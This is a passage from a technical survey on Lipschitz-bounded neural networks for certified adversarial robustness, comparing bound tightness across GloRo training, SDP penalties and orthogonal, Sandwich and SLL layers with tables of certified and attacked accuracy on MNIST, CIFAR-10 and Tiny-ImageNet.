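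The extra output is never the correct label in training, so the usual cross-entropy loss is high for every example that the network misclassifies or can't certify. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't certify any more examples, because it multiplies the lead and U equally, so the network has to increase its leads relative to U. The same product of layer norms applies to the whole input space, so the loss on every uncertified example pushes the same norms down.

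A second version of the loss gave better results. It adds the ordinary cross-entropy of the original classifier to a term, weighted by λ, that rewards the network for certifying whichever class it predicts.

Leino and colleagues compute each layer's norm by power iteration. To save time during training, they run only a few rounds at each step, starting from the previous step's vectors. They run the iteration to convergence before reporting any bound or certifying any test image.

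### The two bounds before and after

The table gives the upper bound, the lower bound from the gradient-ascent search over pairs of inputs, and the mean of the lower bounds for small balls around test images. The MinMax activation sorts each pair of numbers, as MaxMin does. Tiny-ImageNet contains 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes.

| Data and radius | Training | U | L | Mean local lower bound | L/U |
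|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | Standard | 54,000 | 140 | 17.1 | 0.26% |
| | GloRo, ReLU | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 92% |
| | GloRo, MinMax | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | Standard | 12 million | 1,100 | 96.2 | 0.009% |
| | GloRo, ReLU | 18.9 | 11.4 | 6.2 | 60% |
| | GloRo, MinMax | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 | 70% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 0.141 | Standard | 22 million | 360 | 40.7 | 0.002% |
| | GloRo, ReLU | 7.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 43% |
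| | GloRo, MinMax | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 | 47% |

The 92% is Leino and colleagues' own figure, calculated from unrounded bounds. The first version of the paper used only ReLU and already included the standard figures, so the ReLU rows are the closest comparison.

The true constant K certainly fell, because the GloRo network's upper bound is far below the standard network's lower bound on each data set. K dropped by a factor of at least about 44 on MNIST, 58 on CIFAR-10 and 47 on Tiny-ImageNet. Certified accuracy on MNIST also rose, from 0% to 62.8% with MinMax, so the drop in K was not just the result of rescaling. Dividing every score by 50 would lower K but leave every prediction and the certified accuracy unchanged.

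On MNIST, the upper bound exceeds K by at most 9% for the ReLU network and 21% for the MinMax network. Over seven linear layers, a 9% gap averages little more than 1% per layer, compared with a factor of 2.3 per layer for the standard network.

It is less certain that the standard network's bound was looser. Its gap of nearly 400 times could in principle be mostly search shortfall, because gradient ascent may get stuck more easily on a rough function than on a smooth one. But its bound would be as tight as the MinMax network's only if K were about 45,000, which is 320 times the steepest slope the search found. Kuang and colleagues' MNIST network, which has three linear layers, provides independent evidence about standard training. Its product is at least 1.5 times too high, because ECLipsE's bound is lower by that factor. That is more slack than either GloRo network on MNIST can have, although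 the GloRo networks are more than twice as deep. It is therefore sound to infer that training against the product tightens it on MNIST, though nobody knows by how much.

### Differences between the data sets

For the MinMax networks, the ratio falls from 83% to 70% to 47% as the number of inputs rises from 784 to 3,072 to 12,288. Several other things change along with the input size, so the decline is not proof that tightening fails on large images.

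Leino and colleagues mention two of them: the search is harder in higher dimensions, and they used fewer rounds of power iteration on the larger data sets. Their published settings match the second only for the ReLU networks, which used ten rounds on MNIST, five on CIFAR-10 and either one or five on Tiny-ImageNet. All three MinMax networks used five, and their ratio fell anyway.

The paper doesn't discuss that the radius ε on MNIST is also about 11 times the radius on the other two data sets. A larger ε makes the extra output harder to exceed, so training pushed harder to lower U on MNIST. The weight λ was 1.5 on MNIST and 1.2 on CIFAR-10, and it rose from 1.2 to 10 during training on Tiny-ImageNet. Depth can't explain much, as the networks have seven, eight and eight linear layers, but their widths and numbers of classes vary. Shrinking the images of one data set and keeping the rest fixed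 would separate these effects. Without that experiment, the 47% shows only that U is at most 2.1 times K on Tiny-ImageNet.

The activation function seems to affect tightness less. ReLU gave the higher ratio on MNIST, while MinMax gave the higher ratio on the other two datasets, and Leino and colleagues describe the bounds as fairly similar.

### What the remaining looseness costs

Leino and colleagues estimate that certifying the CIFAR-10 network with its lower bound instead of its upper bound would raise certified accuracy from 58% to 64%. At a radius of 0.141, the upper bound of 15.8 requires a lead of 2.23, while the lower bound of 11.0 requires only 1.55. The additional 6% of images have leads between those values.

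K is at least 11.0, so 64% of the test images is the most that any proof about this network's global constant, used as a single number for all inputs, could certify. That figure is not itself a certified accuracy, because K may be as high as 15.8. Attacked accuracy was 69.2%, so even knowing the global constant exactly would leave about five percentage points undecided.

A similar estimate in the first version of the paper put the drop in certified accuracy for the ReLU network on CIFAR-10 at no more than two percentage points, although that network's tightness ratio was lower, at 60%. The drop depends on how many images have leads just below the required one, which the ratio does not measure.

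### Why a penalty can tighten the product

Kuang and colleagues explain the tightening with a network that has no activation functions. Suppose its square weight matrices multiply to the identity, W_L⋯W₁ = I, so the network returns its input and K is 1. They prove that the following three conditions are equivalent:

- the layer product is 1, and therefore exact
- no other matrices that multiply to the identity have a smaller layer product
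- every weight matrix has condition number 1, which means that it stretches all directions equally

The product of the layer norms is at least the norm of the identity, which is 1, and setting every matrix to the identity reaches this minimum. If the product is 1, every matrix must have condition number 1. For the last matrix, the others multiply to its inverse, so its condition number, ‖W_L‖·‖W_L⁻¹‖, is at most 1. A condition number is never below 1, so this one equals 1, and the same argument then applies to the remaining layers. Conversely, a matrix with condition number 1 is a multiple of a rotation or reflection, and for such matrices the product of the norms equals the norm of the product.

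For example, two layers with the diagonal matrices (2, ½) and (½, 2) each have norm 2, so the layer product is 4, although the second layer undoes the first. A penalty on the product can move both matrices to the identity without ever changing the network's output. Standard training has no such penalty and may leave the unnecessary stretching in place.

Kuang and colleagues write that this explains the tight bounds Leino and colleagues found. For nonlinear networks, the explanation also assumes that other weights with a smaller product fit the data equally well, and that gradient descent finds them. The first assumption is plausible for a network with many more weights than it needs. But unlike a linear network, such a network can't always reduce the product without changing the function it computes. Huster and colleagues prove that every ReLU network that computes |x| has an ℓ∞ layer product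 of at least 2, however wide or deep it is, while the true constant is 1. The penalty can bring the bound below 2 only by making the network compute a different function.

This probably happens often, because training images determine the function at only a few points. When a layer stretches directions that no training image uses, the stretch counts fully towards U but doesn't increase any lead, so training can reduce it with almost no effect on the leads.

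### A global constant can certify what a local one can

Leino and colleagues prove that a global Lipschitz constant can, in principle, certify the same points as local constants. Suppose a two-class network's local Lipschitz constants certify a finite set of points to radius ε. Then there is another function that classifies those points the same way and whose global constant certifies all of them to the same radius. Researchers had doubted that a global bound could certify much, because a network may need to be steep somewhere and a global constant applies the steepest slope to every input.

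The proof constructs the function from a Voronoi diagram, which divides the input space into cells. Each cell belongs to one of the points and contains the inputs that are closer to it than to any other. Keep only the walls between cells whose points have different classes, and let d(x) be the distance from x to the nearest such wall. The new function is

$$g(x)=\pm\,\frac{d(x)}{\varepsilon}$$

with the sign given by the class of the nearest point. Moving an input by some distance changes its distance to the walls by no more than that, so the global constant of g is at most 1/ε.

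The last step is to show that the certified points are far enough from the walls. Two certified points of different classes must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise their midpoint would lie within ε of both and would have to belong to both classes. Any input on a wall is equally far from two such points, and no other certified point is closer, so the input is more than ε from all of them. So |g| exceeds 1 at each certified point, which is enough to certify a radius of ε.

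If points at 0, 3 and 6 on a line have classes −, + and −, the decision boundaries are at 1.5 and 4.5. With ε = 1, g rises with slope 1 to a peak of 1.5 at the middle point, then falls with slope −1. It is equally steep everywhere, so its local and global constants agree. Trained networks don't reach this ideal. The mean local lower bound is 35% of U for the MinMax network on MNIST and 6% on Tiny-ImageNet, so a good local certificate might still be several times tighter than U.

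Huster and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2018 and calculated radii for MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the Euclidean norm, 95% of MNIST images are at least 4.06 away from the nearest image of a different digit, so some function certifies 95% of them to a radius of 2.03. For CIFAR-10 the radius is 2.29, about 16 times the radius at which GloRo certifies 58% of images. These functions memorize the images and would probably classify new ones badly, so the comparison exaggerates what a better bound could achieve.

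Both theorems concern the true global Lipschitz constant. A certificate has to use an upper bound on that constant, and the layer product may be far above it for the functions in the proofs.

### What a loose bound prevents a network from learning

Huster and colleagues made this objection before GloRo existed. They measure how much a function bends along a line by its "intrinsic variability", the total amount by which its slope changes plus the size of the slope at each end. The slope of |x| changes from −1 to 1, so its intrinsic variability is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.

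They prove that a ReLU network with ℓ∞ layer product U has a variability of at most 2U along any line, with distance along the line measured in ℓ∞. The line has slope 1 everywhere, so its variability is 2. A linear layer multiplies the largest variability among its inputs by at most its ℓ∞ norm, and a ReLU never increases it. A network therefore needs a product of at least 2 to represent |x|. They extend the limit to Euclidean products with the inequality ‖W‖₂ ≤ ‖W‖_∞, which is not generally true. For example, the column (1, 1) has a Euclidean norm of √2 and an ℓ∞ norm of 1. For one input and one hidden layer, the limit does hold in the Euclidean norm, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

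The theorem limits the radius that a layer product can certify. Suppose n points lie on a line, 3 apart, with alternating classes. The Voronoi function certifies all of them to any radius below 1.5. If a ReLU network certifies them to radius r by its layer product U, its output must change by more than 2Ur between neighbors, so its slope must reach 2Ur/3 in size, with alternating signs. Going from zero through n − 1 such slopes and back to zero takes a variability of at least 4(n−1)Ur/3. This can't exceed 2U, so r is at most 1.5/(n−1). For ten points that is 0.17, about a ninth of the true limit of 1.5. The bound of 1.5/(n−1) holds for every ReLU network, whatever loss or optimizer is used to train it.

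Huster and colleagues trained an MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons and penalized the product of its two matrix norms. A moderate penalty enlarged the radius they could certify. A stronger one lowered accuracy on clean images and eventually stopped enlarging the radius. The same happened on the training images, so the network was underfitting. Extra layers helped only slightly.

They also reproduced an earlier method that penalizes an SDP bound on the two layers together. It certified more. Along one line through the input space, the resulting function had a variability more than twice its bound, so no ReLU network with a layer product that small could have learned it. This is the best evidence that the objection matters for real data as well as for zigzags.

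The objection can hold even if the tightness ratio is high after training. If a penalty excludes every function for which the product is loose, the product will be tight, but the network may still have lost accuracy. Detecting that loss requires a comparison with networks trained under a less restrictive bound.

Leino and colleagues provide such a comparison between ReLU and MinMax. MinMax can compute |x| with a product of exactly 1. The first layer turns x into x/√2 and −x/√2, the activation sorts them, and the last layer subtracts the smaller from the larger and divides by √2. Both weight matrices have norm 1, so repeating the construction to produce longer zigzags keeps the product at 1. Replacing ReLU with MinMax raised certified accuracy from 51.9% to 62.8% on MNIST, from 51.0% to 58.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 15.6% to 22.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. The tightness ratios changed little, with some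 rising and others falling. The bound was evidently reducing the ReLU networks' accuracy even where it was 92% tight.

The loss function also matters. Lipschitz Margin Training, a method from 2018, also uses global products but raises the score of every wrong class by √2εU. Leino and colleagues list its certified accuracy as 40.6% on MNIST and 38.1% on CIFAR-10, well below GloRo with ReLU, although the architectures differ. BCP, which trains against local bounds that take more computation, reached 47.9% and 51.3%. So with the same activation, GloRo's global product did about as well as a local bound. Part of the failure that Huster and colleagues saw may therefore have come from the form of their penalty.

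### Training against an SDP bound

If the product is too restrictive, training can penalize a tighter bound instead. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) does this with LipSDP. LipSDP's inequality is easy to solve for the multipliers when the weights are known, but during training both are unknown and the inequality contains their products. Pauli and colleagues therefore fix the multipliers, which makes the bound somewhat looser, and keep two copies of the weights. Gradient descent lowers the training loss for the first copy. A semidefinite program finds a second copy that has a small Lipschitz bound and stays close to the first, and a further term draws the two copies together. In a variant, the second copy satisfies a prescribed bound at every step.

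They tested the method on MNIST images reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, with 50 hidden neurons.

| Training | Certified bound | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.6 | 96.65% | 56 seconds |
| Weight decay | 9.49 | 90.58% | 57 seconds |
| SDP penalty | 8.74 | 96.45% | 43 minutes |

The SDP penalty reduced the bound elevenfold with almost no loss of accuracy, while a similar reduction from weight decay lowered accuracy by six percentage points. But weight decay penalizes all the weights, including those that hardly affect the largest stretch of any layer. The experiment didn't include a penalty on the layer product, so we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from the tighter bound. Pauli and colleagues also didn't search for lower bounds, so we don't know how tight the bound of 8.74 is.

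Their procedure has no guarantee of convergence. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (Yin and Lesage-Landry, 2026) gives one for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output. The method starts from a trained network and records which neurons are on for each training example. The new weights must preserve this pattern, so each ReLU's choice between passing its input on and outputting zero is fixed for each example, and the network's output there is linear in the first-layer weights. With the output weights and the multipliers also fixed, minimizing the squared error plus a penalty on the squared LipSDP bound is a convex problem that a solver can solve exactly. The method alternates between solving this problem and searching for better multipliers. The starting network always satisfies the constraints, so the objective never gets worse.

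On several small regression data sets, they compared networks of 100 hidden neurons before and after this treatment, under attacks of size 0, 0.1 and 0.2. On four of the data sets, for at least one way of training the initial network, only the treated network had the lowest median error at all three attack sizes. On the others, no method did. The comparison includes gradient descent, adversarial training, and Pauli and colleagues' method, but again no product penalty.

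For networks of this kind, LipSDP exceeds the formal constant F by at most 25%, so penalizing LipSDP restricts the network little more than penalizing F would. But F has the same weakness on zigzags. Let P be the sum of the neurons' positive contributions to the slope and N the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. F is the larger of P and N, while the layer product after the best rescaling is P + N, which is at most twice F. An SDP bound can therefore certify the n alternating points to a radius of at most 3/(n−1). For ten points this is 0.33, compared with 0.17 for the product and 1.5 for the true constant. Huster and colleagues likewise conclude that the paired-layer bound, though better, still becomes arbitrarily bad for oscillating functions.

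### Product penalties and SDP layers at the same bound

Kuang and colleagues test the objection most directly, by training networks to the same certified bound in different ways and comparing their losses. Their method keeps the layer product but changes the activation, replacing each number t with the pair λcos(t/λ) and λsin(t/λ), where the scale λ is learned in training. The derivatives are −sin(t/λ) and cos(t/λ), whose squares add up to 1, so the activation preserves the length of every small change. It also removes the need for biases, because a weighted sum of two sine neurons that differ only in their biases equals a weighted sum of one cosine and one sine. If the two neurons cancel, both weights in the new sum are zero, so the layer product reflects the cancellation, which it misses when the cancellation depends on biases.

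The training objective is the loss plus μU. Every 200 steps, the method multiplies μ by the ratio of U to the target bound, so μ grows while U is above the target and shrinks while U is below it. The control uses the same procedure with ReLU. The other methods compared include Sandwich, which parameterizes the networks that satisfy LipSDP's inequality, and CPL, which uses residual layers. Both meet the target by construction.

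The first task is MNIST classification with hidden layers of 100 neurons at ten target bounds between 10 and 100. The table gives the training loss at five of them.

| Target bound | Sandwich | CPL | Product, ReLU | Product, cosine and sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 × 10^−4 | 3.1 × 10^−4 | 3.3 × 10^−3 | 5.5 × 10^−4 |
| 16.7 | 4.2 × 10^−5 | 3.2 × 10^−5 | 3.2 × 10^−4 | 3.7 × 10^−5 |
| 27.8 | 4.9 × 10^−6 | 1.0 × 10^−5 | 2.0 × 10^−5 | 1.7 × 10^−6 |
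| 46.4 | 8.0 × 10^−7 | 3.6 × 10^−6 | 9.3 × 10^−7 | 2.1 × 10^−7 |
| 100 | 2.1 × 10^−8 | 2.9 × 10^−7 | 1.5 × 10^−8 | 8.4 × 10^−9 |

Cosine and sine had the lowest loss at seven of the ten targets, and CPL had the lowest at the three strictest. The ReLU control's loss was seven to eight times Sandwich's at strict targets but slightly lower than Sandwich's at the three most generous. The over-regularization objection predicts this pattern, because wasting part of the permitted steepness matters most when little is permitted. Cosine and sine avoid most of the disadvantage at strict targets even though their certificate is still a layer product, so the product seems to be a poor match for ReLU more than a poor bound in general.

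The differences between methods are smaller than they appear from the losses, because the loss on a confidently classified example is roughly e^(−m), where m is the lead. At a target of 10, the losses correspond to typical leads of about 5.7 for the ReLU control and 7.7 for Sandwich, so the control's certified radius would be about a quarter smaller. At a target of 100, the leads for the ReLU control, Sandwich, cosine and sine are all within about 5% of each other. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every target.

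A lower loss at the same U suggests that a network makes better use of the permitted steepness, but it is only indirect evidence that the bound is tight. Some activations may be easier to train, and the cosine and sine network also has about 12% more weights than the ReLU control.

The second task also provides lower bounds. Kuang and colleagues trained autoencoders with a certified Lipschitz constant of at most 1. These networks compress an image to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Each network learns the norm used to measure distances. The cosine and sine networks had 12% to 24% less training error than principal component analysis (PCA), the best linear method, at all five compressed sizes. The other networks did about as well as PCA or worse.

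| Method | L/U across the five sizes |
|---|---|
| FullSort, which sorts a whole layer | 65% to 99% |
| Product penalty, cosine and sine | 54% to 77% |
| Product penalty, ReLU | 25% to 52% |
| Sandwich | 11% to 39% |
| CPL | 9% to 46% |

The high ratios are reliable, and for the cosine and sine networks they prove that U is less than twice K. The low ratios are probably due to the limited search, which ran for at most 100 iterations from three starting pairs. CPL's reconstruction error was within half a percent of PCA's at every size. PCA preserves differences between images along its main directions, and it would be hard for a network to match PCA's error without nearly doing the same. CPL's true constant is therefore probably close to 1, even where the search found only 0.09. So the table doesn't show that the SDP-based layers have looser certificates than the product penalty.

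Converting any of these certificates to Euclidean distances multiplies the bound by the condition number of the matrix that defines the learned norm, and the training procedure does not limit that number.

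## Networks whose layers are constrained to a fixed bound

With a penalty on the layer product, the product's final value depends on training. A constraint instead sets an upper bound in advance. If every linear layer has norm at most 1 and every activation function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the layer product is at most 1 whatever the weights are. Multiplying the output by 10 gives a network with a prescribed bound of 10. The upper bound U doesn't grow with depth, and certifying an image takes no extra computation.

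The tightness ratio L/U measures how much of the permitted steepness the trained network uses, which the constraint leaves open. The ratio can be low because the layers stretch different directions, because the search for L didn't find the network's steepest slope, or because the task didn't require steeper slopes.

### What ReLU wastes

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that a ReLU network with one output and weight matrices of Euclidean norm at most 1 is linear if its gradient has norm 1 at almost every input. The same holds for any activation function that acts on each number separately, never decreases and has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

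Backpropagation starts from the output weights and multiplies by slopes and weight matrices in turn. None of these steps can lengthen the gradient, so if the final gradient has length 1, no step shortened it. A ReLU that is off sets one entry of the gradient to zero, which shortens the gradient unless that entry was already zero. If the gradient has length 1 at almost every input, every neuron that affects the output must therefore be on at almost every input, which makes the network linear.

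The function |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so no such ReLU network can represent it. The absolute-value network has two weight matrices of norm √2, and dividing each by √2 to meet the constraint gives |x|/2. Such networks can also represent an asymmetric function such as ReLU(x), which has slopes 0 and 1. For one hidden layer, the limit on bending from the previous section requires a + b ≤ 1 for a V-shaped function with slopes −a and b.

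ReLU(x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so its tightness ratio is 100%. A constrained ReLU network's gradient norm can equal its bound at some inputs, but it can't do so almost everywhere unless the network computes an affine function.

*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) describes how the gradient shrinks over layers. Suppose half the neurons in each layer are off and the gradient is spread evenly over all of them. Each ReLU layer then halves the gradient's squared length, so eight layers make the gradient 16 times shorter. Training can avoid this by keeping more neurons on, and Anil and colleagues observed that it does. In their unconstrained MNIST network, almost no neurons were on for more than 40% of the training images. Under the tightest constraint, about 10% were on for all of the images, so they acted linearly.

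### Orthogonal weights and sorting activations

Anil and colleagues replace ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the numbers within each group of neurons. Its Jacobian reorders a vector's entries without changing the vector's length. They also require every singular value of every weight matrix to be 1. They prove that if the function a network computes has a gradient of norm 1 almost everywhere, one can replace the network's weights with matrices of this kind without changing the function.

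If all the layers are square, the Jacobian is then a product of orthogonal matrices and has norm 1 at every input. K therefore equals U, and the Jacobian norm at any single input attains the bound, so there is no domain factor or search shortfall either.

Layers that increase the number of channels weaken this guarantee, because a backpropagated gradient can shrink as it passes through them. It keeps its length through layers that reduce the number of channels. For example, a network can map x to the pair (x, 0), sort the pair and return the larger number. Both weight matrices have only singular values of 1, but the network computes ReLU(x), whose slope is zero for negative x. Image classifiers usually start by widening three color channels to 32 or more, so even with orthogonal layers, their gradients may be smaller than the bound at many inputs.

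In principle, sorting networks can reach their Lipschitz bound. Anil and colleagues prove that sorting networks with a layer-product bound of 1 can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output arbitrarily closely on a bounded region. In the proof, they run two networks side by side and sort their outputs, which gives the maximum and minimum of the two functions without raising the bound. They measure the layers after the first in the ℓ∞ norm, because stacking two matrices of Euclidean norm 1 can give a matrix of norm √2. They leave open whether the result also holds when every layer has a Euclidean constraint.

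This theorem partly answers the objection of Huster and colleagues, because it shows that some sorting network can certify their alternating points on a line to nearly the full true radius. It doesn't guarantee that training will find that network.

### How to keep a layer orthogonal

For fully connected layers, Anil and colleagues use Björck and Bowie's iteration. In its simplest form, each round replaces every singular value σ with σ(3 − σ²)/2, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. For any σ between 0 and √3, the result is at most 1. Stopping early therefore leaves a layer that shrinks some directions slightly, but the bound still holds, whereas an unfinished power iteration can make a bound invalid. Anil and colleagues run two or three rounds during training and at least 15 at the end.

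Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal because they apply one small kernel to overlapping patches, so making the kernel orthogonal as a matrix doesn't make the whole convolution orthogonal. BCOP, the method of Li and colleagues, builds the convolution from simple steps that preserve length. One step splits the channel values at each pixel into two perpendicular parts, leaves one part in place and moves the other to the neighboring pixel. If the image wraps around at its edges, no values are lost, and the parts that meet at a pixel are still perpendicular. BCOP alternates horizontal and vertical steps and mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix to build a kernel of any chosen size.

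The dimension of the shifted subspace is a whole number, so gradient descent can't change it gradually. BCOP fixes it at half the number of channels. Li and colleagues prove that doubling the channels recovers the other choices of dimension, but BCOP still can't represent every two-dimensional orthogonal convolution.

Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, start from a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A and compute

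$$Q=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$$

which is always orthogonal. With two channels, Q is a rotation, and every angle except 180 degrees is possible. In general the formula misses the orthogonal matrices that reverse some direction, which include all reflections. A Fourier transform turns a convolution with c channels into a separate c × c matrix for each frequency, and applying the formula to each of these makes the whole convolution orthogonal.

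Both methods assume that the image wraps around at its edges. Li and colleagues argue that an orthogonal convolution that pads the image with zeros can't have a kernel larger than one pixel. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) uses zero padding anyway in one of its CIFAR-10 networks, whose padded layers still have norm at most 1 but are not orthogonal at the image's border.

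Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) guarantee less and are simpler to compute. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, take any matrix P and multiply its i-th column by

$$d_i=\Big(\sum_j |P^\top P|_{ij}\Big)^{-1/2}$$

The resulting layer always has norm at most 1, and if the columns of P are perpendicular, all its singular values are 1. Two columns of length 1 with an inner product of 0.6 give singular values of 1 and 0.5, so the layer halves inputs along one direction even though its norm is exactly 1. Three columns at 120 degrees to one another give a norm of only 0.87. Layers with non-perpendicular columns shrink the network's outputs and make the loss harder to reduce, which pushes training towards perpendicular columns. Prach and Lampert inspected a trained layer and found it close to orthogonal.

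### Layers that include the activation

The theorem about |x| applies only if every weight matrix has norm at most 1. Sandwich layers, which Wang and Manchester introduced, drop that condition and constrain each activation layer together with the matrices around it:

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi\,\sigma\big(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}B\,h_{\text{in}}+b\big),\qquad AA^\top+BB^\top=I$$

Here σ is the activation function and Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers that rescales each neuron. The whole layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Wang and Manchester prove that chains of these layers, scaled to a prescribed bound, give exactly the networks that satisfy the LipSDP inequality for that bound. Training can therefore use ordinary gradient descent without solving a semidefinite program.

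The absolute-value network fits this design without loss. If B is the column (1, −1)/√2 and both rows of A are (1, 0)/√2, then with ReLU and no biases the layer maps x to (|x|, 0), and its weight matrices have norm √2. The dead-zone network has a LipSDP bound of 2 although its true constant is 1, so it has to be halved to fit a bound of 1, which reduces its true constant to 1/2.

The SDP-based Lipschitz layer, or SLL, from work by Araujo and colleagues in 2023, achieves something similar with a residual connection:

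$$h(x)=x-2\,W T^{-1}\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x+b)$$

T is a diagonal matrix large enough that T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues. For a one-dimensional input with W = T = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|. If the columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1, T can be the identity, and the layer reflects the input along the directions of the active neurons. It then preserves gradient norms even though it uses ReLU. CPL, one of the methods in the comparison by Kuang and colleagues, is the special case in which every diagonal entry of T is ‖W‖².

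### How much of the bound trained networks use

Wang and Manchester tested these designs on a square wave with one input, which jumps between 0 and 1 at three places. A jump is infinitely steep, so a good fit should be as steep as the bound allows. Each network had eight hidden layers and about 130,000 parameters. The researchers used a gradient search over pairs of inputs to find the lower bound.

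| Prescribed bound | L/U, Sandwich | L/U, SLL | L/U, orthogonal | L/U, AOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 90.5% | 72.8% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 94.0% | 67.9% | 64.5% | 47.9% |

With only one input, a search is very unlikely to miss the steepest slope, so these ratios should be close to K/U. The default activation was ReLU, so the orthogonal networks probably lacked the sorting activation that Anil and colleagues propose combining with orthogonal weights. The result is therefore weak evidence about networks that use both.

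At a bound of 1, every layer of the AOL, orthogonal and Sandwich networks reached at least 99.1% of its own bound. The looseness in the AOL and orthogonal networks therefore came from how the layers combined, because the direction one layer stretched most was not the direction the next layer stretched most.

The Sandwich network also allows an unusually precise measurement of how loose a layer product can be, because its true Lipschitz constant lies between 0.999 and 1. The product of its weight norms is about 65.9, so that bound is too large by a factor of about 66. This is an average factor of 1.6 for each of the nine weight matrices, close to the 1.45 per layer inferred from Xu and Sivaranjani's random networks.

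The ratios may be lower at a bound of 10 simply because few training points lie on the ramps. At that slope each of the three ramps is only 0.1 wide, so together they contain about 22 of the 300 points, and training gains little from making the ramps steeper.

Anil and colleagues used a harder test, based on the Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions. This distance is the largest difference any 1-Lipschitz function can have between its average values on the two distributions. They trained constrained networks to maximize this difference for pairs of distributions at a distance of exactly 1, where the best function is a cone with slope 1 everywhere.

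| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A function with Lipschitz constant K can produce a difference of at most K between such distributions, so each entry is a lower bound on K, apart from sampling error. The FullSort networks therefore attain their bound even with 512 inputs, where a search over pairs of points might well fail. The low ReLU values don't prove that K is low for those networks. If one distribution is entirely at 0 and the other is split evenly between −1 and 1, −ReLU(x) has constant 1 but produces a difference of only 0.5, because ReLU is steep on only one side of 0.

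The gap between the bound and the observed Lipschitz constant was smaller on real images. Anil and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with orthonormal weights and a Lipschitz bound of 10, then computed the Jacobian norm at the training images. The ReLU network's observed constant was closer to 8 than to 10, a tightness ratio of roughly 80%, and the GroupSort network's was much closer to 10.

Li and colleagues compared convolutional networks by using them to estimate the Wasserstein distance between real photographs and images from a generator. The true distance is unknown, so only the order of the estimates matters. With MaxMin, BCOP reached 9.91. Dividing each convolution by its largest singular value gave 7.39. This division caps the norm but doesn't control the other singular values, and many had fallen to zero by the end of classifier training. BCOP with ReLU reached 8.28, so the orthogonal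 weights and the sorting activation both helped. On CIFAR-10, replacing the division with BCOP in the same architecture raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 53.6% to 58.3%, although U was 1 in both cases.

The 2026 autoencoders of Kuang and colleagues point the same way, since the measured tightness ratios there were highest for FullSort.

An easily overlooked layer can also keep a network below its prescribed bound. For image classification, Wang and Manchester's AOL networks average the activations over 4-by-4 windows. That operation has norm 1/4, so unless the code rescales it, these networks can reach at most a quarter of their prescribed bound. This may partly explain why their largest AOL network classified 31.6% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, while Prach and Lampert reported 43.7% with an architecture that has no such pooling.

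### Certified and attacked accuracy

For large classifiers, researchers more often publish certified accuracy and accuracy under attack than a lower bound on K. The share of images that are truly robust lies between the two. In 2021, Leino and colleagues collected the following figures for CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or 0.141. The attack was PGD, which takes repeated gradient steps towards an error and returns to the allowed ball after each step.

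| Method | Clean | Attacked | Certified | Attacked minus certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley layers | 75.3% | 67.6% | 59.1% | 8.5 points |
| BCOP | 72.4% | 64.4% | 58.7% | 5.7 points |
| GloRo | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% | 10.8 points |
| BCP | 65.7% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 9.5 points |
| Kolter and Wong | 60.1% | 56.2% | 50.9% | 5.3 points |
| Lipschitz Margin Training | 63.1% | 58.3% | 38.1% | 20.2 points |

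Architectures and data processing differ between the rows, and Leino and colleagues call the figures ballpark. Kolter and Wong's method has the smallest difference but doesn't use a Lipschitz constant, so the smallest difference doesn't indicate the tightest Lipschitz bound.

To see what the difference contains, take one correctly classified image whose class leads a rival by m. Let U and K now be the upper bound and the true constant of that lead. The certified radius is m/U. Let r be the distance to the nearest input where the rival wins, K_r the lead's Lipschitz constant within that distance of the image, and r_a the distance at which an attack succeeds. Then

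$$\frac{r_a}{m/U}=\frac{U}{K}\cdot\frac{K}{K_r}\cdot\frac{K_r\,r}{m}\cdot\frac{r_a}{r}$$

and every factor is at least 1. U/K is certificate slack. K/K_r exceeds 1 if the network is flatter near this image than at its steepest point. The factor K_r·r/m exceeds 1 if the steepest slope doesn't continue all the way to the decision boundary, and r_a/r is the shortfall of the attack.

The third factor can be large even for a network that preserves gradient norms perfectly. Suppose the lead is |x| + ½ and the image is at x = 1. The lead there is 1.5 and the slope has size 1 everywhere except at zero, so the certified radius is 1.5. But the lead never falls below ½, so no perturbation changes the prediction. The Lipschitz constant is already exact, so a better estimate of it can't increase the certified radius.

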